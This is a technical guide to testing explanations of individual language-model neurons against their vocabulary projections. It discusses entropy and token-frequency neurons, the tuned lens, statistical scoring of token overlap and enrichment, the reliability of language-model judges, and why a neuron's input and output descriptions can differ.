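Some neurons have large output weights but hardly change the logits directly. Gurnee and colleagues found one, neuron 945 in the last layer, while examining the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 Medium. Training penalised large weights, so a neuron that kept them was probably useful. Neuron 945 had the 15th-largest weights in the model, but its vocabulary projection had the lowest variance of all. It also cannot act through later neurons or attention heads, because no layers follow it.

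The final normalisation still follows the neuron, and it divides the residual stream by its scale $s$. A neuron that adds a long vector increases $s$, which moves all the logits closer together. If $s$ rises from 2 to 2.5, a gap of 4 between the top two logits shrinks to 3.2. The odds of the first token over the second fall from about 55 to 1 to about 25 to 1, but the order of the tokens stays the same. The usual formula for the direct effect holds $s$ fixed, so it omits this change.

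Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at increasingly large values and compared the effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The scale of the normalisation rose sharply and the predictions became much less certain, but the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. They named it an entropy neuron, after the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. In some cases, though, a higher activation lowered the entropy, so they say the mechanism may be more complicated.

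In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to rank the 768 directions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream by how strongly the unembedding responds to them. The response drops to almost nothing at around direction 755, so the last dozen or so directions have little direct effect on the logits. The six entropy neurons they studied, all in the last layer, write almost exclusively to those directions.

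Next they measured how much of each neuron's effect depends on the normalisation. They replaced the neuron's activation with its average and recorded the change in the model's loss (its prediction error) in two ways, first letting $s$ change as it normally would and then holding it at its original value. The first measurement gives the total effect, TE, and the second the direct effect, DE. The share that depends on the normalisation is

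$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{DE}}{\mathrm{TE}} .$$

For 100 randomly selected neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For entropy neurons, the share was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, explains some of the difference. A version of Pythia 160M trained with dropout had more directions that the unembedding maps close to zero than a version trained without it. In models like Gemma, an entropy neuron can therefore still have a direct effect worth examining.

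These neurons matter to the model's behaviour. Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small slightly worsens correct predictions but reduces the loss from confident mistakes, such as when the model wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes". Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 tokens repeated once, which make the next token easy to predict. Preventing the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average during the repetition cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. An input explanation such as "text that repeats an earlier passage" might describe part of this behaviour well, but a list of promoted tokens could not confirm or refute it.

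Kurtosis doesn't expose an entropy neuron, because it ignores the size of the scores. Tiny scores can still have heavy tails, and the tokens at the top may even look related. The analyst should check the length of the output weights and the variance of the cosines together, since large weights with very low variance are the warning sign. Stolfo and colleagues offer a more specific test, the fraction $\rho$ of the output weights' length that lies in the directions the unembedding responds to least. If the columns of $V_0$ are those directions (about the bottom 1%), then

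$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_0^{\top} w \rVert}{\lVert w \rVert} .$$

A value near 1 means that the neuron writes almost nothing the unembedding can turn into logits.

### Neurons that follow token frequency

Stolfo and colleagues found another class of neurons, called token frequency neurons, for which the projection is informative but the list of top tokens is not. These neurons change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text. If the constant of proportionality is 0.1, a token that is a thousand times as common as another gains 0.69 in logit relative to it, which doubles its odds relative to that token. The list then has very common tokens at one end and very rare ones at the other, with no topic at either end.

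The experiment used Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. When this model is uncertain, its predictions move towards the tokens' overall frequencies in that text, so shifting the logits along the frequency direction can adjust confidence. To find neurons that do this, Stolfo and colleagues again replaced activations with their averages, but kept the component of the logits along the frequency direction unchanged. This substantially reduced the effect on the loss for five neurons in the last layer, so a good part of their effect comes from shifting the logits along that direction. They also found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

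Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M shows how misleading a list of the top 50 tokens can be. The neuron suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This moves the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, because the model on average predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. An explainer given only the top 50 would probably describe it as a neuron for obscure strings. Correlating the scores with log frequency across the whole vocabulary reveals the pattern, and the analyst can do this for any model with a reasonable estimate of token frequencies.

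### Early neurons and roles without a token

The usual difficulty in early layers is that most of a neuron's influence is indirect. Oh and colleagues trained three language models of 405 million parameters and examined every neuron in them. Most neurons acted through the input weights of later layers, and the few that visibly affected the logits were mostly in the last layers. These models are small, and larger ones may differ in degree.

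Such neurons can still be important. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a separate, later study, examined neurons that respond alike in five independently trained models. Switching them off increased the loss significantly, and those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output. Switching neurons off measures their total effect, so these results are compatible with a negligible direct effect.

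A clear list from an early layer needs particular care. Gurnee and colleagues found that many neurons in the first two layers activate on one word or word fragment. They think the model uses these neurons to add detail to its embedding of that token for later layers to use. In a model with a single matrix for embedding and unembedding, the projection of such a neuron could easily have the word itself at the top. This would seem to confirm an explanation like "the word 'on'", although the model has just read that word and may have no tendency to produce it next. Whole residual stream vectors show a similar effect. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens often returned the current input token in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M.

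Other neurons have a role that doesn't correspond to any token. Gurnee and colleagues describe neurons in the first three layers of GPT-2 Small that respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is. They also found neurons that switch attention heads off. An attention head distributes a fixed total of attention over earlier positions, and many heads can give all of it to the first token, from which they copy very little. In the median head of GPT-2 Medium, the output from that position is about 19 times smaller than the average output from the others. Neuron 3594 in layer 4 increases the attention that a head in layer 5 gives to the first token, which shrinks the head's output. The neuron's output weights have a precise function, but comparing them with the unembedding would reveal nothing about that function. The relevant comparison is with the weights of the attention head.

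### What the tuned lens corrects

The tuned lens, developed by Belrose and colleagues, addresses the trouble with early layers by translating a vector into the form the last layer uses before applying the unembedding. Belrose and colleagues identified two faults in the ordinary logit lens. It leaves out everything that later layers add, including what they add on average to any text, and it assumes that all layers represent information in the same way, although the representation drifts from layer to layer. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average predictions from the logit lens differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. This is a very large discrepancy, given that the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

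For each layer $\ell$, the tuned lens learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$. It replaces the residual stream vector $h$ with

$$A_\ell h + b_\ell$$

and then applies the final normalisation and the unembedding as usual. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the resulting predictions are as close as possible to the model's own. The constant makes up for the average contribution of later layers, and the matrix for the drift. The tuned predictions were much less biased and considerably more accurate than those of the logit lens.

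To adapt this to a neuron, an analyst would project $A_\ell w$ instead of $w$. The constant drops out because it is the same whether or not the neuron is active. If later layers convert an early neuron's output in a roughly fixed way, this projection may give a readable list where the direct projection gave noise. That list estimates the direct effect plus a typical part of the indirect effect, so the analyst should not report it as the direct effect alone.

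There is little evidence for this adaptation, since Belrose and colleagues tested the lens mainly on whole residual stream vectors, which are a different kind of input from single output weights. The lens also has limits that better training would not remove. Each layer's matrix describes an average over many texts, so it misses effects that depend on context or on an attention head carrying the neuron's output to another position. The lens also learns from correlations. If a neuron usually activates alongside others that promote "war", the matrix may associate its direction with "war" even if the neuron contributes nothing to that prediction. Because every logit still comes from the unembedding, the lens cannot name a role such as tracking position.

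### Whether to go on

The analyst can now sort neurons by what to do next with each one. In the tests below, the scores exclude glitch tokens, and the random vectors have been projected through the same unembedding.

| Finding | Next step |
|---|---|
| Middle or late layer, kurtosis around or above the layer's 90th percentile, and little correlation with token frequency | Proceed to scoring, and read the end of the list where the outliers are |
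| Kurtosis above that of random vectors but ordinary for the layer; or a clear list in an early layer; or two broad groups of tokens | Proceed with caution, and treat a poor match as inconclusive |
| Large output weights with very low variance; or scores that follow log frequency; or scores that look like those of random vectors | Go straight to intervention |

The analyst should check the third row first, because an entropy neuron can pass a test based on kurtosis. Partition neurons need a different reading from the others in the second row, because their top 50 tokens may be an arbitrary sample of a group of thousands. It is better to test properties such as a leading space or a capital letter across the whole vocabulary.

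The 90th percentile is a rule of thumb taken from the concept vectors, and nobody appears to have tested it as a filter for checking explanations. A strict cut-off there would discard half of the known concept vectors in Llama-2-7B, so neurons with ordinary kurtosis go into the cautious group. A neuron that goes straight to intervention keeps its explanation for now, because an uninformative projection is not evidence against it.

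## Scoring the match between tokens and explanation

Once a neuron's projection has passed as informative, the analyst should write down which tokens the explanation predicts before reading the promoted tokens. An explanation like "business and competition" is so loose that a reader who has already seen the list can connect it to " net", " coach" and " price", although those words would suit "sport" or "shopping" just as well.

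### Turning the explanation into predictions

An input explanation can predict the tokens a neuron promotes, either because those tokens name the concept or because they tend to come next in the text. Some explanations predict no tokens.

| Input explanation | Tokens that name the concept | Tokens likely to come next |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | " Monday", " Tuesday", " Sunday" | " morning", " night", " afternoon" |
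| Full stops | "." | " The", " It", " But" |
| Words just before " an" | None | " an" |
| The token's position in the text | None | None |

The two kinds of prediction need separate scores. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) described both the text that activates SAE features of Gemma-2-2B and the effect those features have on output. Of the 215 features with good descriptions of both, only 29% promoted the same concept they responded to. If neurons behave similarly, a set of naming tokens alone would miss most of what they promote. Hits among the naming tokens may also be weaker evidence about output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that SAE features whose activations closely match their own top tokens were relatively ineffective at changing what the model writes.

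To find the tokens likely to come next, the analyst can take the texts with the strongest activations, count the token right after each peak, and keep the tokens much more common there than in ordinary text. For Miller and Neo's neuron, this would give " an". For the naming tokens, a language model can draft a few hundred words in one call. Each word must be a single token. GPT-2 splits " Carole" into " Car" and "ole", for example, and a high score for " Car" is weak evidence that the neuron promotes names.

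A person or model without access to the token list should make the predictions. If neither kind of prediction yields any tokens, the analyst should record that and move on to intervention, because no token list could then confirm or refute the explanation.

### Counting overlap

The simplest score is the number of predicted tokens among the 50 most promoted. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a predicted set of $K$ and a list of $n$, the expected number of hits by chance is

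$$\frac{nK}{V} = \frac{50 \times 300}{50{,}257} \approx 0.30$$

for GPT-2's vocabulary and a predicted set of 300. One hit means very little, since about a quarter of random lists would have at least one. Two or more would occur in under 4% of random lists. Nine hits are 30 times the expected number, which is a strong match, and a standard calculation (the hypergeometric distribution) puts the probability of nine or more at about 1 in 60 billion.

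That probability is far too small, because it is calculated as if tokens were independent draws. A neuron that promotes " war" will probably also promote "war" and " War". *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) explains that most tokenizers store a word once with a leading space and once without, and usually have separate entries for "The", "the" and "THE". *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024) estimates that variants in spacing, capitalisation and number make up around 40% of the vocabularies of modern large models.

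Suppose every word has three forms that always rise and fall together. The predicted set then contains 100 words, the list contains about 17, and the nine hits count as three. The probability of three or more matching by chance is about 1 in 7,500, which is still good evidence, but the naive figure was too small by a factor of several million.

Merging the variants before counting only partly solves the problem, because related words such as " coffee" and " tea" also tend to rise together. Geneticists face the same problem when testing whether a set of related genes is unusually active. In simulations, *A general modular framework for gene set enrichment analysis* found that p-values that assume independence were too small for sets of correlated genes. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* raises the same objection to comparing a gene set with randomly drawn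 genes, and notes that many researchers prefer to shuffle the patients' labels, which preserves the correlations between genes.

The nearest equivalent for a neuron is to keep the predicted set fixed and count its hits in the lists of all the other neurons in the layer. If 15 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 small have nine or more hits, this neuron's nine hits put it in the top 0.5%, however the tokens are related. Counting the hits takes a few seconds of computing, so most of the work in an overlap count is writing the predicted set.

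The usual error is a false miss, where the neuron promotes words that fit the explanation but that nobody thought to include in the set. A larger set reduces these misses but increases chance hits. Accuracy over the whole vocabulary is a poor score, because predicting that the neuron promotes nothing would be right for 99.9% of tokens. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes the failure of some explanation metrics in its sanity checks to this kind of imbalance in the data.

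A plain count also gives the first token on the list no more weight than the fiftieth. Liu and colleagues use a weighted version, in which a language model marks the tokens that fit the description. The score is

$$\frac{\text{increases in matching tokens} - \text{decreases in matching tokens}}{\text{all increases}},$$

with 0.5 as the pass mark. They apply it to logit changes that they measure by intervening on SAE features, but the formula works equally well with the scores in a neuron's vocabulary projection. In the toy example from earlier, " war" scored 1.6, " trade" 0.4, " bank" −0.7 and " cat" −0.8. The description "conflict" covers only " war" and scores 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.8. The description "nouns" covers all four and scores (2.0 − 1.5) / 2.0 = 0.25. The subtraction penalises broad descriptions, which a plain count of hits would reward.

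### Token set enrichment

An overlap count is of little use when the explanation covers thousands of tokens, such as all words in capitals. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin (2024) borrowed a test from genetics that uses the whole ranking of tokens. They call it token set enrichment analysis.

The analyst sorts the vocabulary from the highest score to the lowest and walks down it, keeping a running sum. The sum rises at each token in the predicted set and falls at every other token. In the simplest version, after $i$ tokens it is

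$$R(i) = \frac{\text{predicted tokens so far}}{K} - \frac{\text{other tokens so far}}{V-K}.$$

The enrichment score is the value of $R(i)$ furthest from zero. It is near 1 if the whole set is at the top, near −1 if it is at the bottom, and near 0 if the set is scattered. In the weighted version in *Ranking metrics in gene set enrichment analysis*, items with more extreme scores raise the sum more.

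In a vocabulary of ten tokens, a predicted set of three might rank first, second and fifth. The sum then goes 0.33, 0.67, 0.52, 0.38, 0.71 and falls back to zero, so the score is 0.71. Of the 120 possible placements of three tokens, 10, or about 8%, score at least as high. By contrast, a score of only 0.04 for a set of 2,775 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would occur less than once in 1,000 random orderings. *rapidGSEA*, a paper on software for the genetic test, warns that an enrichment score has no significance until it is compared with scores obtained by chance. Other neurons in the layer are again a better comparison than shuffled tokens. With such large sets, a score can be clearly above chance and still reflect a shift too small to matter for the model's predictions.

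Bloom and Lin tried the method on the 5,000 SAE features with the highest skew from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They defined some token sets by spelling and others with an automatic part-of-speech tagger, and added the 300 most common American boys' names and girls' names. They did not use p-values or correct for the number of tests, so their results are best read as case studies.

The top tokens for feature 89 suggested that it promotes pairs of capital letters after a space. The enrichment score for the all-capitals set (2,775 tokens) suggested a broader role, and a plot of the scores showed many kinds of capitalised token shifted upwards. The activating texts supported this, since the feature improved the model's predictions before all-capitals text of various lengths. An analyst who saw only the top tokens would have marked the explanation "text in capitals" as too broad.

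Feature 5382, for verbs ending in "-ing", had the highest score. A few tokens in the set had low scores, including " Viking", "Ring" and "String". The tagger had labelled these as verbs, so the fault was in the token set.

Other results were misleading. Feature 18006 scored highly for both past participles and past-tense verbs. Most English verbs have the same form for both, so the analyst would have to compare pairs like " began" and " begun" to tell the two explanations apart. Feature 2896 scored highly for boys' names and not for girls' names, but Bloom and Lin concluded that it doesn't promote names as such. The tokens it raised included titles like "Mr", the tokens it suppressed most were mostly about women, and it seemed to activate on punctuation after "he" or "his". The explanation "boys' names" would have passed the test, but a description based on gender fits the evidence better.

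An enrichment score supports an explanation only against the alternatives the analyst also tried. The score takes very little computation, and one token set can serve for thousands of neurons, but building a clean set takes work. Checking only one explanation per neuron limits the number of tests. Trying five sets on each of 5,000 features, as in the spelling experiment, makes 25,000 tests, of which about 25 would pass a 1-in-1,000 threshold by chance.

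### Blind matching

Many explanations describe a theme that is hard to turn into a set of tokens. For these, a person or a language model can read the explanation and several token lists, one from the neuron and the rest from other neurons in the same layer, and pick the list that fits best. With five lists, a random guess is right 20% of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a similar test with three options, but the options are text from steered models instead of token lists.

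One correct pick is weak evidence about a single neuron's explanation. Repeating the trial with new distractors (the lists from other neurons) adds less evidence than independent trials would, because the neuron's own list is the same each time, and a list that fits by coincidence will keep being picked. The probability of guessing correctly four times out of four is therefore 0.16% only if the guesses are independent. The method is better suited to judging a batch of explanations. For 20 neurons and five lists each, guessing would give four correct picks on average, and ten or more only about 0.3% of the time.

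The choice of distractors largely determines how hard the task is. For the GPT-2 neuron that promotes drinks, burgers and sushi, the explanations "food and drink", "restaurants" and even "things people buy" would probably all be enough to pick the right list if the distractors were four random neurons. If the distractors promote vegetables, kitchen tools and the names of restaurant chains, a vague explanation is not enough. If they promote nearly the same drinks, even a perfect explanation does no better than chance, so a wrong pick is not evidence against it. A sensible compromise is to run the test once with random distractors and once with neurons whose projections are moderately similar, and to report the two results separately.

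All the lists must also be equally readable. If the neuron's own list has a clear theme and the distractors are noise, the judge can pick it out without using the explanation. Established scoring methods have shortcuts of this kind. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined a Neuronpedia test in which a language model reads an explanation and a snippet with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit. For 500 SAE features of GPT-2 small, 91% of the activating snippets had the strongest activation on the centre token. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered yes whenever the centre token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.98, against 0.84 for the language models. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. Under a more cautious assumption about their positions, the rule's accuracy was still 0.88.

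Chen found a similar weakness in OpenAI's data on neurons. The files list each neuron's most strongly activating excerpts first. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, a rule that predicted activity on the first five excerpts had a correlation of 0.23 with the real activations, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's simulations, which used the explanations. These results don't prove that the language models relied on the shortcuts, and in the few snippets where the position of the mark and the right answer disagreed, the models rarely followed the position. Still, a high score isn't evidence for an explanation if a rule that ignores the explanation scores higher.

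For blind matching, the corresponding control is to give the judge an explanation from a different neuron and count how often the judge still picks the original neuron's list. The rate should be close to chance. The analyst can also check how often a simple rule, such as picking the list with the highest kurtosis, selects the correct list. The order of the lists should be random in every trial.

### Describing the tokens separately

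A fourth method has one model describe the promoted tokens without seeing the explanation, then has a person or a second model compare that description with the explanation. The suppressed tokens are described separately. Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated descriptions from tokens alone in this way, except that each description covered both the promoted and the suppressed tokens. They estimated that finding the tokens took about 1/140 of the computation needed to collect activating texts for the MLP features of Gemma-2 2B. Most of the method's computation goes to the two or three language model calls per neuron.

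They prompt the model for a cohesive theme and an answer that ignores noise. The model has no option to say that a list lacks a theme, so it will supply one regardless. A prompt for checking explanations should allow the answer "no common theme", and some of the lists should come from random vectors, to measure how often the model finds themes in random lists.

A judge that sees the explanation and the tokens together can look for links between them, though this setup would be quicker. Suppose each token has an independent 5% chance of a plausible link to an unrelated explanation. A list of 50 tokens will then contain 2.5 such links on average, with a 92% chance of at least one. A judge that reports these links and dismisses the other tokens as noise will make nearly any explanation look partly right.

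No study seems to have directly compared joint and separate judging for neurons' token lists, but related work supports the concern. In *LatentLens* (2026), a study of models that process images, a language model judged whether words fitted a region of a picture. It made more misinterpretations when given full sentences instead of single words, including associations where there may have been none. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tell their judge of steered text not to make "far-fetched connections".

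The prompt in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives the explainer model both activating text and output tokens, with instructions to treat the text as the primary evidence and consider the tokens only if they show a clear pattern. These instructions are reasonable for writing a label, but in a check they would let the judge dismiss as noise any tokens that contradict the explanation.

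Comparing the two descriptions requires a fixed scale. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses a five-point scale with an example for each point. "Dogs and cats" against "farm animals" gets 2, "sunny weather and rain" against "climate conditions" gets 3, and "jazz musicians and concerts" against "music" gets 4. A judge unsure between 4 and 5 must choose 5. This rule makes the scale lenient, so an analyst looking for errors should reverse it. Measuring the similarity of the descriptions with text embeddings takes less compute, but it would probably rate "promotes words about war" and "suppresses words about war" as nearly identical.

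Two descriptions can also differ by accident, because descriptions depend heavily on the prompt and on the model that writes them, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in their survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. The analyst can generate several descriptions from the same token list and compare them. If they agree only at level 3, then level 3 is the best match an explanation could achieve.

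### How reliable the judges are

The evidence on language-model judges is mixed, and their performance depends on the task. Avrahamy and colleagues had a judge choose the better of two descriptions of a neuron and compared its choices with those of three graduate students on 50 items. The order was random, and the students did not know which method had produced each description. The judge agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with one another. But choosing between two descriptions is easier than deciding whether one is good enough.

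Judges can be much too generous on that harder kind of decision. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and three psychologists each assessed 723 candidate SAE features. The model accepted 286 and the psychologists 138, with 103 in common. The model accepted three quarters of the features that the psychologists considered valid, but the psychologists rejected almost two thirds of the features it accepted.

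Liu and colleagues compared two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol, on the same SAE features. The judges reached the same pass or fail decision for 87% of the output descriptions, but agreed only 80% of the time on whether the input and output descriptions had a meaningful connection. Two human researchers, asked to classify the connection for 40 features, chose the same category 70% of the time. Both people and models are evidently less reliable at judging a connection than at marking which tokens fit a description. Two judges can also agree and both be wrong, because they may find the same invented connection plausible.

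*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a general critique of language-model judges, warns that small changes to the input can completely change a verdict. An analyst can test for this by rewording the explanation and shuffling the tokens. A second test is to replace half of the fitting tokens with random ones, which should lower the score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* treats failing such checks as a reason not to rely on a metric, but notes that passing them doesn't prove the metric is good. An analyst with two judges can keep the lower of their scores, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) does to avoid giving too much credit to wrong or incomplete explanations.

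### Choosing a method

The choice of scoring method depends mostly on how precisely the explanation defines a set of tokens. When more than one method applies, an overlap count or enrichment score is preferable to a judge's opinion because anyone can recompute it from the same token set.

| Explanation | Method | Cost | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word or a small set of words, such as days of the week | Overlap count, with spelling variants merged | One predicted set, little computing | Missing words that fit but were not in the set |
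| Text that comes before particular words, such as " an" | Overlap count with the tokens likely to come next | A count over the activating texts | Including words that are common everywhere |
| A large class with a clear rule, such as "-ing" verbs or capitals | Token set enrichment | One clean set, reusable for many neurons | Mislabelled tokens, or a related set that fits better |
| A loose theme, such as business and competition | Separate description and comparison | Two or three model calls per neuron | A generous judge, or a theme found in noise |
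| A batch of explanations from one explainer | Blind matching | One judgement per trial, plus choosing distractors | Distractors that are too easy or too similar |
| A role without tokens, such as tracking position | None of these; go to intervention | No scoring cost | Treating a poor match as a refutation |

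## What a mismatch says about the explanation

A low match score does not by itself count against an explanation, because a neuron's input and output sides often differ even when both are described accurately.

### How often the two sides agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two descriptions by hand for each of 100 SAE features of Gemma-2 2B, half from the MLP layers and half from the residual stream. One description was written from text that activates the feature and the other from the feature's vocabulary projection. They sorted the pairs into four groups.

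| Relation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | The tokens concern dramatic, horror and suspense stories, and the activating text has much the same theme |
| Complementary | 23% | The activating text refers to political events and milestones, and the tokens concern days, weeks and months |
| Tokens more general | 23% | The tokens cover birdwatching and ornithology, and the activating text covers something narrower |
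| Unrelated | 13% | The activating text mentions notable places, organisations and events, and the tokens concern self-reflection and purpose |

These shares describe 100 SAE features, not neurons, and a single neuron is more likely to mix several concepts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also considered only descriptions that had passed two tests. In the input test, sentences written to fit the description had to activate the feature more than neutral sentences did. In the output test, a judge had to match the description to one of three sets of text from steered models. Among Gemma's residual stream features in general, descriptions from activating text passed the output test only 49% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The selection therefore probably removed many of the worst mismatches before the sorting began.

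With 100 features, a share of 13% is compatible with a true rate between about 8% and 21%. The token descriptions also did not separate promoted from suppressed tokens, so the "similar" group may include features that suppress the concept they respond to. Liu and colleagues found a lower share, 29%, for features that promote the concept they respond to, which suggests that the share depends a lot on how one selects features and defines a match.

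### The feature that promotes "war"

The feature that activates on business text and promotes "war" has two complementary descriptions. The input explanation, "competitive business and finance", would match the promoted tokens poorly, because the tokens that name this concept, such as " market", " profit" and " rival", have nothing to do with war. The output explanation, "war", would be an excellent match, but on its own it would wrongly suggest that the feature activates on text about armies and battles.

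Combining the two halves gives a more specific claim, that the feature makes the word "war" more likely in text about commercial or social rivalry. Neither half alone predicts "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war". The combined claim is also easier to refute, because the feature should be active after "The two studios started a bidding" and much less active after "Britain fought in the Second World", although "war" is a likely next word in both.

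If the feature's activation peaks right before " war", counting the tokens that follow each peak, as in the overlap score, would reveal the connection. If the feature is active throughout a sentence about business, " war" may follow too few of the peaks to be noticeable in the count. The analyst then has to search the activating texts for the promoted tokens and see which phrases they occur in.

### Next-token neurons

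Many mismatches arise because the explanation names the token on which the neuron activates, while the neuron promotes the token that comes next. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, call neurons that are strongly associated with one predicted token "next-token neurons". They find them by giving each neuron the score

$$s_i = \max_t \; w_i \cdot e_t,$$

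where $w_i$ is the neuron's output weights and $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$. In GPT-2 Large, the neurons best aligned with a token were mostly in the later layers, so Neo and colleagues took the 40 highest-scoring neurons from each of the last five. For each neuron they then picked the 20 prompts, out of 10,000, that activated it most.

One of these neurons, in layer 31, promotes " go". It activates on the token just before " go" in "politicians come and go", "she left to go to the washroom" and "you can give it a go". Those tokens are "and", "to" and "a", so an explainer that concentrates on them might write "short function words". But the three phrases have little in common except " go". A neuron that promotes " as" similarly activates in "as early as", "such as" and "so long as".

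Neo and colleagues think that different attention heads recognise the different contexts and activate the same neuron. To test this, they took the dot product of each head's output with the neuron's input weights. For a neuron that promotes " number", one head contributed in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another in phrases such as "passport number". The evidence that heads specialise like this in general is weaker. GPT-4's explanations of the heads had an average accuracy score of 0.575 in GPT-2 Large, against 0.558 when the team repeated the procedure with randomly chosen late neurons.

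Describing the activating text by what follows it can fix a next-token mismatch. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a late-layer neuron as activating before forms of the word "be" in any language. It also examines sentences that begin like "The secretaries near the cars", where the model has to choose between "have" and "has". On the last noun, the relevant neurons were mostly very late ones that encode whether the coming verb is singular or plural. An explanation such as "vehicles" or "nouns after a preposition" would miss what they contribute.

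A next-token neuron can also suppress the token it activates on. In an example from *Circuit Insights* (2025), the input tokens are "on" and "pada" (Indonesian for "on"), the promoted token is "behalf", and the suppressed tokens are "on" and "in". An analyst checking the explanation "the word 'on'" might see "on" among the suppressed tokens and conclude that the neuron's purpose is to suppress that word. A simpler reading is that the neuron predicts "behalf" after "on", and suppresses "on" and "in" because a second preposition rarely comes straight after "on".

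To confirm a next-token mismatch, the analyst checks whether a promoted token follows the activation peaks in several unrelated contexts. The analyst can also project the neuron's input weights onto the embedding to list the tokens that would activate it, and compare these with the promoted tokens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) makes this comparison for SAE features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of features with a coherent list of output tokens rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. Coherent lists of input tokens were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Most features in that model therefore have at most one coherent list, of input tokens in early layers or output tokens in late ones.

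The comparison is less useful in Gemma-2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Liu and Deng also found that the input and output vectors of its SAE features are closely aligned, so the two lists tend to look alike.

### Neurons that remove what they detect

If the words in an explanation are at the bottom of the token list, the neuron may suppress the concept that activates it. The cosine that Gerstner and Schütze measure between input and output weights shows this relation directly, without any text or tokens:

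$$\cos(w_{\text{in}}, w) = \frac{w_{\text{in}} \cdot w}{\lVert w_{\text{in}}\rVert \, \lVert w\rVert}.$$

The sign matters because the neuron adds $aw$ to the same residual stream it has just read from. Leaving normalisation aside, the amount of the detected direction in the residual stream changes from $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ to

$$w_{\text{in}} \cdot (x + aw) = w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + a\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot w).$$

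Suppose $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ is 2 and the activation is 3. If $w_{\text{in}} \cdot w$ is 0.4, the neuron's output raises $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ to 3.2, and if it is −0.4, the output lowers it to 0.8. In a gated neuron whose gate is open, the activation changes sign along with $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$. Starting from −2 with an activation of −3, the results would be −3.2 and −0.8. A neuron with a positive cosine therefore strengthens the component of $x$ along $w_{\text{in}}$, whether that component is positive or negative, and a neuron with a negative cosine reduces it. Gerstner and Schütze call these effects enrichment and depletion.

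In a gated neuron, the gate vector $w_{\text{gate}}$ can add a condition. In the paper's example, a neuron strengthens a prediction of "review" only if the model also expects a verb. The paper calls this conditional enrichment when $w_{\text{gate}}$ points in a different direction from the output weights. It sorts all neurons into six classes, using 0.5 as the threshold for a cosine that clearly differs from zero.

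In all 12 models studied, conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers, and the last few layers tend towards depletion. The models come from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families and have between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. The first layer varies from model to model, and some models also have many conditional depletion neurons in the later-middle layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of the neurons have output weights clearly aligned with at least one of their input vectors, in either direction. The share reaches half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these aligned neurons perform conditional enrichment.

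Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early-middle neurons add related information to a concept, such as "Dublin" when they detect "Ireland", while the late ones remove attributes that aren't needed for the next prediction. They had not yet tested this by disabling the neurons. The pattern doesn't hold in older models without gating. In GPT-2, the depletion neurons are mostly in earlier layers, and in Meta's OPT, some early neurons detect particular tokens and then suppress them. An early GPT-2 XL neuron that suppresses the word in its OpenAI explanation would therefore not be surprising.

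A mismatch between the two sides can therefore be the neuron's function. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B suppresses " again" when its activation is positive. Its strongest positive activations are often on punctuation, before words such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The neuron may be suppressing " again" there because it is similar to the right word and would otherwise compete with it. On the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the activation is weakly negative, so the neuron promotes " again". The label "suppresses 'again'" would be wrong for these negative activations.

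Another OLMo neuron promotes " these" when the model is predicting words like "today" or "nowadays" but not yet " these". For example, it activates on a sentence about how quickly social media tools change, which could well continue with "these days". An explanation such as "text about current trends" would seem unrelated to the token. Gerstner and Schütze picked neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers, and acknowledge that their interpretations may not apply to other neurons.

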